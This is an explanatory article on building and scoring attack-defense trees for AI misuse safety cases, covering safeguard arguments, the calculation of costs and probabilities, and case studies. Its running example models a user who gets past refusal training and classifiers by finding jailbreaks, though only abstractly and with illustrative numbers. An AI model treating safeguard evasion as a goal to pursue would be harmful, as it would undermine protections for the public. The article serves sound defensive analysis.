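# Attack-defense trees as evidence in safety cases against AI misuse

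## What attack-defense trees and misuse safety cases are

An attack-defense tree is a diagram from computer security that splits an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it and attaches defenses to the steps they block. In a safety case, a developer argues claim by claim, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI researchers and developers have taken up the practice. A misuse safety case covers the danger that people will deliberately use an AI model to cause serious harm. The developer has to work out what an attacker might try and what would stop each attempt, and an attack-defense tree can record both. It is less obvious that a tree can serve as evidence, because its contents may be guesses.

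### Attack trees

Reliability engineers have long used fault trees to trace how small failures combine into an accident. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of the field, credits Weiss with applying the idea to security in 1991, in a tree for gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. Amoroso proposed something similar in 1994, and Salter and colleagues first used the name "attack tree" in 1998. The cryptographer Schneier popularized the method with a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999). By 2013, Kordy and colleagues counted more than 30 related methods.

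In Schneier's first example, the root at the top of the tree is the goal of opening a safe. Below it are four alternatives: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination splits into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which requires both overhearing a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination in it. Alternatives form an OR node, and steps that are all required form an AND node. Leaves are steps that the analyst does not break down further. A route is a set of steps that together reach the root, such as cutting the safe open (one step) or eavesdropping (two steps).

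The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upward. Schneier begins with "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In the toy tree, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The analyst can work out costs in a similar way. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore any attack that costs more.

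Analysts can also use a tree to test a defense before paying for it. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead. The next cheapest attack limits how much a defense can help, and that limit is hard to see without comparing the attacks side by side. Schneier made the same point about the e-mail encryption program PGP, whose users worried about key length when an attacker would have found it far easier to record what they typed.

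The same attack-defense tree can give different results for different attackers, so analyzing one requires some idea of who is attacking. For example, a criminal gang may accept the risk of prison and pay for an expensive attack, while a bored graduate student will probably not bribe anyone.

### Defenses and counter-attacks

In Schneier's trees, a defense appears only as a change to the numbers on the tree. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) argued that security is an arms race, in which better defenses lead to more sophisticated attacks, and that a plain attack tree cannot show this exchange. It added defense nodes. A node can have children of its own kind, which refine it by AND or by OR, and one child of the opposite kind, which counters it. That countermeasure can be refined into several, so an attack step can face any number of defenses, and each defense can be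 countered by another attack. Circles stand for attacks and rectangles for defenses. Solid lines show refinement, dotted lines show countermeasures, and an arc across the solid lines marks an AND.

Their example is a fictitious data center that wants to keep its customers' data confidential. Passwords control access, but people choose names and ordinary words, so an attacker can try dictionary words until one works. The center responds by requiring strong passwords. Its staff then write them on sticky notes or reuse them on weaker systems, and both habits allow new attacks. The center's physical defenses have a similar problem. A guard backs up the locks but carries keys to every room, so an attacker can now bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard with both greater numbers and weapons. The center counters all three attacks with video cameras.

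The root of this tree is a defensive goal, protecting the data. The method allows the root to be either side's goal, and for misuse the natural choice is the attacker's. Here, a step that the analyst does not split further is called a leaf, even if a countermeasure is attached to it. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013), which describes a free program for drawing such trees and computing their values, uses the stricter term "non-refined node".

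### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. At the time, many industries showed that a plant was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a developer could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which the UK AI Security Institute adopts for AI in *Safety cases at AISI*, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

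Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its setting, for instance a model that anyone with a free account can use online. The objectives define "safe enough". In their sketch, the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and evidence such as test results and expert consultations supports those claims.

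Two notations are common for setting out a safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines Goal Structuring Notation as a graphical language for claims, the evidence for them and the context in which they hold. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the arguments explain how evidence or smaller claims support a larger claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses this second notation to argue that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites that template as a sign of a wider shift towards evidence from testing, because engineers can often prove things about a conventional system from its design but have to test an AI model to learn what it does.

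In both notations, the writer of a safety case can record a defeater next to a claim. A defeater is a stated reason why the claim might be false or its support might fail.

A safety case can also be drawn as a tree, so the two are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example in which three smaller claims support the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline. The root of a safety case tree is something the developer wants to be true, while the root of an attack tree is something the developer wants to prevent. AND and OR are also swapped, because the developer must claim that every one of an attacker's alternatives fails, but has to block only one step when the attacker needs several together. An attack-defense tree can therefore supply a list of the claims that a safety case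 has to support, provided that the tree is right.

Buhl and colleagues cite engineers who argue that safety cases give false assurance, because a sound one is hard to write and just as hard to review. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they do. Adding an attack-defense tree does not remove these problems, and it gives the reviewer a second structure to check.

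### Two arguments about misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and from mistakes the system makes unknowingly. The distinction matters for the choice of method because the adversary in misuse is a person with a goal, a budget and limited patience, much like the people who want to get into Schneier's safe.

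A developer can argue in two ways that misuse will not cause serious harm. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot help an attacker enough to matter. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which use proxy tasks because testing the real thing would be unethical. These tasks can be multiple-choice exams on the relevant science, longer tasks that the model carries out with tools, or trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. Low scores support the argument if the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

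A safeguard argument is that the model could help with misuse but safeguards prevent it from doing so. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments about advanced AI into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, and safeguard arguments fall under control. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts after evaluations have shown that the unprotected model gives meaningful help. An inability argument is then unavailable, however good the safeguards are. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to work for early safety cases and later be replaced by other arguments. By May 2025, Anthropic had activated a stricter tier of safeguards for its newest model.

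Safeguards are measures that hinder misuse. The usual ones, most of which appear in the example by Clymer and colleagues, are these:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers, which are separate models, screen each request and each answer, and they block and log what they judge harmful.
- Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.
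- Account bans shut out users who keep making suspicious requests, and in serious cases the developer also reports them to the authorities.
- Access restrictions reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users.
- Bounties pay people to report jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse.
- Patching trains the model and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups such measures by purpose: some keep bad actors from accessing the model, some deny harmful answers to those who gain access, and some keep the other safeguards working as attacks change. Preventing theft of the model is a separate task, because a thief who had the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it without any of these protections.

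Developers measure how well their safeguards work by hiring a red team, a group of people who try to get past them. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a hired tester, so Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. The AI Security Institute treats a red team's failure as negative evidence, which counts only if there is separate reason to believe the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed.

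### A running example

Suppose that a user wants two kinds of harmful help from an AI assistant that its developer hosts online. One is help with planning. The other is troubleshooting, for when the plan runs into difficulties. The user has to keep an account open (step a), get planning help past the safeguards (step b) and get troubleshooting help past them (step c). Each kind of help also requires an open account, so the goal needs (a AND b) AND (a AND c). As an outline, with the defenses attached:

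- Goal: obtain both kinds of help (AND)
  - Obtain planning help (AND)
    - a: keep an account open. Defenses: identity checks, account bans
    - b: get planning help past the safeguards. Defenses: refusal training, classifiers
  - Obtain troubleshooting help (AND)
    - a: keep an account open. Defenses: identity checks, account bans
    - c: get troubleshooting help past the safeguards. Defenses: refusal training, classifiers

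Counter-attacks would go one level further down. A banned user may try to open a new account, and a user the model refuses may look for a jailbreak. The developer may then patch that jailbreak.

Safeguards mostly slow people down, so the developer needs to know by how much. A perfect safeguard would make this analysis unnecessary, because blocking a, b or c alone defeats the attacker's goal.

Step a is deliberately listed twice. Kordy and colleagues describe an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. Opening three doors takes longer than opening one, but the number makes no difference if the analyst only wants to know whether the attacker can open them. Similarly, the assistant's user may get both kinds of help through one account, or may lose that account after the first and need another. The outline alone doesn't show whether a should count once or twice, because that depends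 on what the analyst is calculating and how the service works.

Anyone who offers a tree like this as evidence has to answer two questions. The first is whether it contains every route that matters to the claim. This tree has a single route and no OR nodes, which should make a reader suspicious. The user might get the planning help from another company's assistant or a knowledgeable acquaintance, and need this assistant only for the troubleshooting. Schneier advised tree builders to pass their work to someone else for additions, repeatedly and perhaps over months, and admitted that they might still forget an attack. Kordy and colleagues called their own data-center scenario "obviously incomplete". When the value at the root is the attacker's lowest cost, omitting an alternative route can make the system look safer than it is, but never less safe, because adding an alternative never raises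 the lowest cost. *Safety case template for frontier AI* turns the assumption that a breakdown covers everything into a separate claim attached to the argument, so a reviewer can ask what supports it.

Schneier invented the values in his safe example and said so. For a real system, he calls for painstaking research, repeated as attacks get easier. ADTool can check that a leaf value falls within the permitted range and compute the values of the nodes above it, but it can't check whether the leaf value was measured or guessed. For the hosted assistant, somebody has to find out how long an account lasts once its owner starts asking for harmful help, and how much work it takes to get each kind of request answered.

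## What the mathematics of the trees proves

Suppose someone has measured how much work each step takes a user of the hosted assistant in the running example. Keeping an account open (step a) takes 5 days, getting planning help past the safeguards (step b) takes 20, and getting troubleshooting help past them (step c) takes 8. An analyst can combine such numbers into a single figure for the attacker's goal, and researchers have proved when that figure is right. The fastest method generally requires that no step appears in the tree twice. Step a appears twice in the running example, so the usual calculation makes the safeguards look better than they are.

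### When an attack succeeds

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) defines the trees precisely enough for a computer to process. Arrows lead down from a single root and never form a loop. Each node belongs to the attacker or the defender. It is a leaf, an AND node, an OR node or an inhibition gate, which joins a step to the countermeasure that stops it. A node may have several parents, so the diagram is not always strictly a tree, though researchers still call it one.

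In this model, the defender first decides which defenses to switch on. The attacker sees these choices and decides which steps to carry out. The structure function takes both sets of choices and gives every node the value 1 (achieved) or 0 (not achieved). AND and OR nodes follow Schneier's rules for possible and impossible attacks. A leaf is 1 if its owner carries it out, and an inhibition gate is 1 if its step is 1 and its countermeasure is 0.

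When the root is the attacker's goal, the attack succeeds if the root is 1. In the running example with every defense off, that happens only if the user carries out a, b and c. Listing a twice makes no difference here, because "a and a" is true exactly when a is true. If the developer switches on a classifier that guards b, the gate above b is 0 whatever the user does, and so is the root.

The same gate handles counter-attacks. *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) uses a tree for stealing money from a bank account. The thief can watch the victim type a PIN at a cash machine. If the victim covers the keypad, the value of watching becomes 0. If the thief has hidden a small camera in the right place, the value of covering becomes 0 and the value of watching returns to 1.

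### From leaf values to the root

The structure function outputs only yes or no. To calculate a cost or a probability, the analyst chooses an attribute domain, which consists of a set of permitted values, an operation for OR nodes and an operation for AND nodes. Schneier's cost calculation, for instance, uses values from zero to infinity and takes the minimum at OR nodes and the sum at AND nodes. An infinite cost means the attacker cannot reach the node.

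Other questions need other operations. We can illustrate several by adding an alternative to the planning half of the running example, in which the user asks a knowledgeable acquaintance instead of the assistant. The acquaintance route takes 30 days, needs a skill rating of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.03. Step a takes 5 days, needs skill 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5, while step b takes 20 days, needs skill 4 and succeeds with probability 0.1. These numbers, like all those in the running example, are illustrative.

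| Question | OR node | AND node | Result for planning help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, or shortest time if steps follow one another | minimum | sum | min(5 + 20, 30) = 25 |
| Shortest time if steps run side by side | minimum | maximum | min(max(5, 20), 30) = 20 |
| Lowest skill | minimum | maximum | min(max(1, 4), 1) = 1 |
| Probability of the best route | maximum | product | max(0.5 × 0.1, 0.03) = 0.05 |

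The bottom-up algorithm visits each node once, so a tree twice as large takes roughly twice as long. Listing and comparing all the routes would be far slower. If a goal has ten parts and the attacker can achieve each part in three ways, the tree has 30 leaves but 59,049 routes.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that the shortcut gives the same answer as the full list if every node has only one parent and the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. Mauw and Oostdijk had proved a version of this earlier. For costs, the second condition means that adding 5 to the cheaper of two options gives the same result as adding 5 to both and then taking the cheaper: 5 + min(20, 30) = min(5 + 20, 5 + 30). The operations in all four rows of the table meet this second condition.

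A reader can still reach a false conclusion by combining correct results. The 25 days in the table is for the route through the assistant, which requires skill 4, while the skill rating of 1 is for the route through the acquaintance, which takes 30 days. Combining the two figures would wrongly suggest that a novice could do this in 25 days. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, avoid this error by calculating several values together and keeping every route that no other route beats on all of them. Here, their method keeps both routes.

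The question also has to be complete. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, note that "What are the costs?" has no answer until the analyst specifies whose costs, whether to take the lowest, average or highest, and whether the attacker can reuse a tool. In case studies, they found that people who worked from the picture understood the same tree differently from people who worked from the formulas. In a safety case, the wording of the claim at the root therefore determines which row of the table applies.

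### The best route or any route

"What is the probability that the attack succeeds?" is an incomplete question of this kind. Suppose an OR node has two branches, which work with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who tries only the better branch succeeds with probability 0.2. If the branches are independent, the probability that at least one works is higher, at 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28, where the last term corrects for counting the cases in which both work twice.

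The gap between the two figures widens as a tree gains branches. With ten independent branches at 0.1 each, the best route still has a probability of 0.1, but the probability that at least one works is 0.65. Fila and Wideł list the maximum for OR nodes, while Kordy and colleagues use the formula that accounts for overlap. Misuse claims usually concern whether anyone causes the harm by any means, and a determined user can try several routes. The best-route figure is then at best equal to the correct one and otherwise too low.

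The "at least one" figure also fails the distribution test. Suppose either kind of help were enough, so that the goal became (a AND b) OR (a AND c), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 for a, b and c. Factoring out a gives 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. Working bottom-up gives 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.145, because the calculation treats the account in each branch as a separate event. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that this probability does not fit their general framework, although an analyst can still calculate it bottom-up by subtracting the true overlap at each OR node.

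Multiplying probabilities at AND nodes assumes independence too, which is doubtful when the same classifier guards two steps, since safeguards can fail together.

### The same step twice

In the original running example the user needs both kinds of help, and each requires an open account. The bottom-up algorithm charges for the account in both halves:

| | Bottom-up | Counting a once |
|---|---|---|
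| Cost in days | (5 + 20) + (5 + 8) = 38 | 5 + 20 + 8 = 33 |
| Probability of success | (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 |

If one account serves for both requests, the right-hand column is correct. The bottom-up figures overstate the attacker's work by five days and halve the chance of success, so both errors make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The bottom-up figure for the lowest cost can never be too low, because it is always the cost of some successful attack with one or more steps counted more than once. Similarly, the bottom-up probability of the best route is never too high. But the bottom-up probability that at least one route works can be too high or too low, as the 0.145 above shows.

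Whether the left-hand column is wrong depends on the service. In *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) calculate one example both ways. An intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and can open either barrier. The intruder can also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. If one badge works at both barriers, the cheapest attack is to forge it for $100. If each barrier needs its own badge, the cheapest attack is to distract the guard and follow the employee, for $110. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg show that both readings are legitimate and fit in one mathematical framework, provided that the analyst states how shared steps behave.

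For the assistant, the length of an attack depends on whether the developer bans the account before the second harmful request. If the developer never does, the attack takes the user 33 days. If the developer always does and the user has to start again, it takes 38. If the ban comes in time in 40% of cases, the average is 35. A developer who wants to claim 38 days therefore needs evidence about bans, which the tree can't supply.

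In the bank tree, double counting changes which attack appears cheapest, as well as the cost. A fake bank website can capture both the victim's user name and password, so one phishing attack serves two steps. The bottom-up algorithm counts its cost twice and gives a lowest cost of 165, for a thief who hides a camera, watches the PIN, steals the card and withdraws cash. The correct answer is 140, for phishing, stealing the phone that receives the bank's confirmation codes, and making a transfer, so a defender who relied on the algorithm would have prepared for the wrong attack. Fila and Wideł find the same problem with times in place of costs, where the bottom-up answer is 135 and the correct one is 125, again for a different attack.

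Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up algorithm stays correct with shared steps when it computes the lowest skill needed, or the shortest time when steps run side by side. For example, if step b needs skill 4, needing it twice still takes skill 4, because the maximum of 4 and 4 is 4. With shared steps, the algorithm can give wrong costs and probabilities, which are the values that a misuse safety case is most likely to use.

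### Why shared steps are hard to calculate

One repair is to keep track of which steps the attacker has already paid for. This is easy in the running example, which has only one route, but not in general, because the cheapest choice in one part of the tree depends on the choices in all the others. A step that looks too expensive in each place where it appears may still be part of the cheapest attack, because the attacker pays for it only once.

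*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, and the 2022 paper extends the result to attribute domains in general. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. The proof translates a well-known kind of logic puzzle into attack trees. The puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions. Each condition, such as "the first is yes or the third is no", is met if any one of the answers it lists is correct.

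One such translation gives each unknown two leaves, "yes" and "no". The root is an AND node over two kinds of OR node. Each unknown has an OR node that requires the attacker to pick at least one of its two leaves, and each condition has an OR node that requires at least one of the answers the condition accepts. With 50 unknowns, every successful attack needs at least 50 leaves. An attack with exactly 50 leaves gives each unknown one answer and meets every condition, so it solves the puzzle. Anyone who could always find the smallest attack quickly could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. The problem is hard because the two kinds of OR node share leaves.

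The result concerns the worst case, and practical trees are often much easier to analyze. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues propose using a binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which each question is whether the attacker carries out the step at one leaf of the tree. Each path includes a leaf at most once and ends in success or failure, and identical parts of the flowchart are merged. The analyst then works backward from the ends, starting with a remaining cost of zero for success and infinity for failure. At each question, the analyst compares the cost after "no" with the cost after "yes" plus the cost of the step, and keeps the lower.

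The small example has three steps, which cost 3, 2 and 4. The attacker needs the first or the second, and also the second or the third. Bottom-up, each half costs 2 and the total is 4, which counts the second step twice. The flowchart starts by asking whether the attacker takes the second step. If "yes", the attack succeeds at a cost of 2, and if "no", the attacker needs both other steps, at a cost of 7, so the minimum is 2, which is correct. For the running example, the same procedure gives 8, then 28, then 33, because every "no" ends in failure.

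The flowchart can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, and its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb. They can also save work by separately calculating any part of the tree that shares nothing with the rest. The method does not cover trees that combine shared steps with a required order, such as when planning has to finish before troubleshooting begins. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues listed efficient calculation for such trees as an open problem.

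### What each defense buys

So far the defenses have been fixed, but a developer also wants to know which ones are worth the money they take or the annoyance they cause users with innocent requests. Suppose the attacker has three routes, which cost 5, 10 and 20. One defense costs 4 and blocks the route that costs 5, another costs 6 and blocks the route that costs 10, and no defense blocks the route that costs 20.

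| Defenses switched on | Defender's cost | Attacker's lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Against the 5 route | 4 | 10 |
| Against the 10 route | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 20 |

Spending 6 on the second defense alone achieves nothing, because the attacker still has the route that costs 5. The other three rows, (0, 5), (4, 10) and (10, 20), form the Pareto front. At each of these points, the defender can't make the attack more expensive without spending more. These defenses cannot raise the attacker's cost above 20, however much the defender spends.

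Copae and colleagues calculate such fronts for whole trees. In the bottom-up version, each node carries a list of pairs instead of a single number, and before moving up, the algorithm drops any pair that another pair beats. For trees with shared steps, they again use a decision diagram, but all the questions about defenses must come before any about attacks, because the attacker chooses after seeing what the defender has done.

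They applied both versions to the bank tree, where covering the keypad costs the defender 30 and confirmation codes cost 20. Counting the cost of phishing twice gives the front (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165), so a defender would cover the keypad first. The correct front is (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140), so a defender would start with the codes. Spending 30 on the keypad alone would gain nothing, because the thief's cheapest attack is phishing, which costs 80 whether or not the keypad is covered. For a developer choosing between safeguards, picking the wrong one is a more serious consequence of double counting than a total that is a few days too high.

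A front can be as large as the number of combinations of defenses. Copae and colleagues construct a tree in which every combination lies on the front, so 20 defenses would give more than a million pairs. In practice, most combinations are eliminated early. The researchers timed the algorithms on an ordinary desktop computer, using randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes. For trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the bottom-up algorithm took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagram took about 1,000 seconds. Trying every combination of attack and defense took nearly 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

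*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) handles shared steps with integer linear programming, a standard optimization technique, instead of decision diagrams. The method finds the trade-off between an attack's cost and the damage it does, and on 500 random trees it was much faster than listing the attacks.

These sizes are probably sufficient for a tree that covers one kind of misuse of one AI model. Copae and colleagues cite an estimate that attack trees in practice have between a few dozen and several hundred nodes. They had to generate trees at random because they found few published ones with more than 50 nodes, and owners usually keep trees with more than 100 nodes confidential. Random trees may share steps in different patterns from real ones, so the timings are only a rough guide.

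### Safeguards that leak

The definition of the inhibition gate is a bigger problem for AI than computing time. An active defense stops a step completely unless the attacker defeats the defense itself, so Kordy and Wideł give every defender action an infinite cost for the attacker. This suits a bank transfer that can't go through without a code. But if a developer draws a classifier as a plain defense on step b, the attacker's cost becomes infinite as soon as the classifier is on. The tree's safeguards are then perfect by assumption, although classifiers miss some requests and people find jailbreaks.

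The simplest way around this is to include the leak in the leaf value. The 20 days for step b can mean 20 days of work against the existing safeguards, with no gate in the calculation. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which builds attack-defense trees for a medical system based on a language model, treats defenses similarly, where a defense node stands for a family of controls that "raises the difficulty of satisfying that node rather than simply 'removing' it". But one number now covers both the step and its safeguards, so to learn what the classifier contributes, the developer needs a second value for b, measured with the classifier off.

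A defense can also have a probability of success. If an attack step works with probability x when unopposed, and the defense stops it with probability y, the attack gets through with probability x(1 − y). Kordy and colleagues work through a tree for attacking a server, in which every action, including the firewall, succeeds with probability 0.4. The outside attack that the firewall opposes gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Two other ways in have probabilities of 0.16 and 0.4, so the probability that at least one of the three works is about 0.62. The formula holds only if the actions are independent. An attacker who is good at writing harmful requests is probably also good at disguising them, in which case x(1 − y) is too low.

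Roy, Kim and Trivedi proposed attack countermeasure trees in 2010, and the survey by Kordy and colleagues describes them. These trees give separate probabilities to detecting an attack and to mitigating it, which suits safeguards such as account bans. If a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests but the developer acts on only half of the flags in time, the defense stops 45% of harmful requests, assuming detection and timely action are independent.

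A counter-attack node represents the leak as work that the attacker has to do. The 20 days of step b become 2 days to write the requests and 18 to find a jailbreak, and the 8 days of step c become 2 days for the requests and 6 for a different jailbreak. The classifier is now an ordinary defense that blocks completely, and each jailbreak is a countermeasure against it. The total is still 33 days, but the tree also shows how much of that time the classifier adds. With the classifier off, the attacker needs 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 days, so the classifier adds 24.

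The split also shows a step that the user may be able to reuse. If the jailbreak that took 18 days also works for troubleshooting requests, the user doesn't need the other one, and the total falls to 5 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 27 days. The classifier then adds 18 days instead of 24. With b and c as single leaves, no algorithm could have found this saving, because the shared work was included in two separate values. The theorems about shared steps apply only to steps that the analyst has drawn as shared. Counter-attack nodes therefore seem the best choice where one method of evasion might work for several steps, although they require the developer to measure more leaf values.

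None of these repairs deals fully with repeated attempts. A probability of 0.1 for step b might refer to one attempt or to everything that a user tries. If it refers to one attempt, and attempts are independent, a user who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 0.88. But attempts may not be independent, because each failure may bring a ban closer or teach the user something. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models this by counting the failures at every control and letting the attacker switch to another control after each failure. It finds that a defender who assumes the attacker follows a simple rule of thumb can be badly misled. A tree with fixed leaf values can't represent this history, so each value must be accompanied by the number of attempts it covers.

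### Uncertain values and given trees

Real leaf values are rarely as exact as 5, 20 and 8. In *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) call this a key bottleneck and replace each value with a fuzzy number, which records how plausible each of a range of values is. They prove that a bottom-up algorithm can carry fuzzy numbers to the root. Plain ranges give a simpler example: if a takes 3 to 7 days, b takes 10 to 40 and c takes 4 to 16, the total is between 17 and 63 days. A safety case that claims at least 30 days would pass with the single figure of 33 but would be in doubt with the range. The calculation can't reduce the uncertainty in the leaf values, so a root probability calculated from expert guesses is still a guess.

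The theorems also take the list of routes as given. A computer can sometimes write the list. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) derives attack trees from a program and a formal model of what an attacker can do to it. By definition, such a tree includes every attack in the model, but it can miss routes that the model leaves out. No comparable model exists for everything that a person might type into an AI assistant.

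The mathematics guarantees only that the calculation is correct, given the tree and its leaf values. In the running example, with one account and separate jailbreaks, 5, 20 and 8 days add up to 33. If a skilled user could actually get planning help past the safeguards in 2 days rather than 20, the true total would be 15, even though the original sum was calculated correctly.

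## Case reports of trees built for real systems

Analysts have built and scored large attack-defense trees for a warehouse, a cash machine and a healthcare assistant based on a language model. Their reports show that this is feasible and describe how they arrived at leaf values and what they learned about the systems' defenses. The reports are much weaker evidence that the root values are accurate, because testing their accuracy requires comparing them with what attackers achieve. Only the cash-machine team compared a calculated value with outside data, and it used the same kind of data to correct the tree.

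### A warehouse and a cash machine

*Attribute Decoration of Attack-Defense Trees* (Bagnato, Kordy and Meland, 2012) studied a warehouse that tracks its goods with RFID tags, small labels that readers at the loading docks detect by radio. The attacker's goal was to stop the tracking from working. The tree had 59 attack nodes and 20 defense nodes. Four people from research and industry supplied the attribute values, two playing attackers and two playing defenders. They used short scales, such as cheap, average or expensive, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

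*Attack–Defense Trees*, Schweitzer's doctoral thesis (2013), describes the process. The players had nine attributes to rate and left 15.3% of the values blank. Some attributes were defined too loosely. For example, the two attackers had different skills in mind when they rated whether a step needed a special skill. The team kept only cost, difficulty and time, which left 237 values to settle. For 188 of them, it averaged the two ratings, weighted by confidence. For example, one player rated entering through the gate "trivial" (1) with confidence 5 and another rated it "moderate" (2) with confidence 4, so the average was (1 × 5 + 2 × 4) / 9 = 1.44, which rounds to "trivial". For the other 49, a rating was missing or the two were far apart, so the players agreed on a value in a meeting, which took two hours instead of the planned one.

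The tree was also unevenly detailed, which averaging could not fix. To keep it manageable, the team had analyzed only two of the attacker's six main options in detail, removing a tag and blocking the radio signal. But the cheapest and easiest attack was disabling the backend computers, and the fastest was disabling a tag. The team had not broken down either of these, so the results depended on two rough guesses and not on the detailed branches. Schweitzer advises refining all branches to a similar level and warns that any forgotten node could change the outcome.

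The team also assumed that every defense in the tree was in place and worked perfectly. Schweitzer calls this a safe solution, because the calculated cost of the cheapest attack is then never below the true cost. A misuse safety case needs a calculated cost that is never above the true cost, because overstating the attacker's cost overstates how safe the system is.

The study led to a set of guidelines, and a later case study on power meters, *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power*, followed them.

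*Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM* (Fraile, Ford and colleagues, 2016) models crime against a cash machine in a gas station. The team consisted of a specialist in financial security, a second industry expert who checked quality, and two academics who knew the method. The four took six days to build the tree, and the owner of the case study spent another ten days preparing documents and data. One sub-branch, in which criminals connect their own device to the machine's computer, contains 900 routes.

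The team started from the categories in industry crime reports, which gave it a list of known attacks to check the tree against. It also repeatedly listed the routes that the tree implied. This exposed a mistake in an early draft, which joined physical and software attacks with an AND node, so some routes required a criminal to use explosives and malware in the same attack.

The probabilities appear only in a longer manuscript of the study. The financial specialist estimated them for all the leaves, and the others checked them. For card skimming, in which criminals copy cards with a hidden reader, installing the reader succeeds with probability 0.85, cloning the card always succeeds, and the countermeasures stop the attack with probability 0.68. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.85 × 1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272. Fraile and colleagues compared this with a figure of about 0.3 from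 historical data and industry surveys, and took the small difference as a sign that the tree and its values were sound.

The match with history is weak evidence of how well the countermeasures work. The team revised the tree or its values whenever a calculated figure was far from the expected one, so some agreement was guaranteed. Different leaf values can also produce the same total. If criminals managed to install the reader only half as often (0.425) and the countermeasures stopped only 36% of attacks, the result would again be 0.425 × 0.64 = 0.272.

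Adding the defenses was harder than building the attack side. Blocking a stolen card limits the loss but does not prevent the theft, and after long discussions the team had not found a satisfactory place for it in the tree. Account bans on an AI assistant pose a similar difficulty, because a ban that follows a harmful answer may prevent another but can't undo the first.

### Three trees for a healthcare assistant

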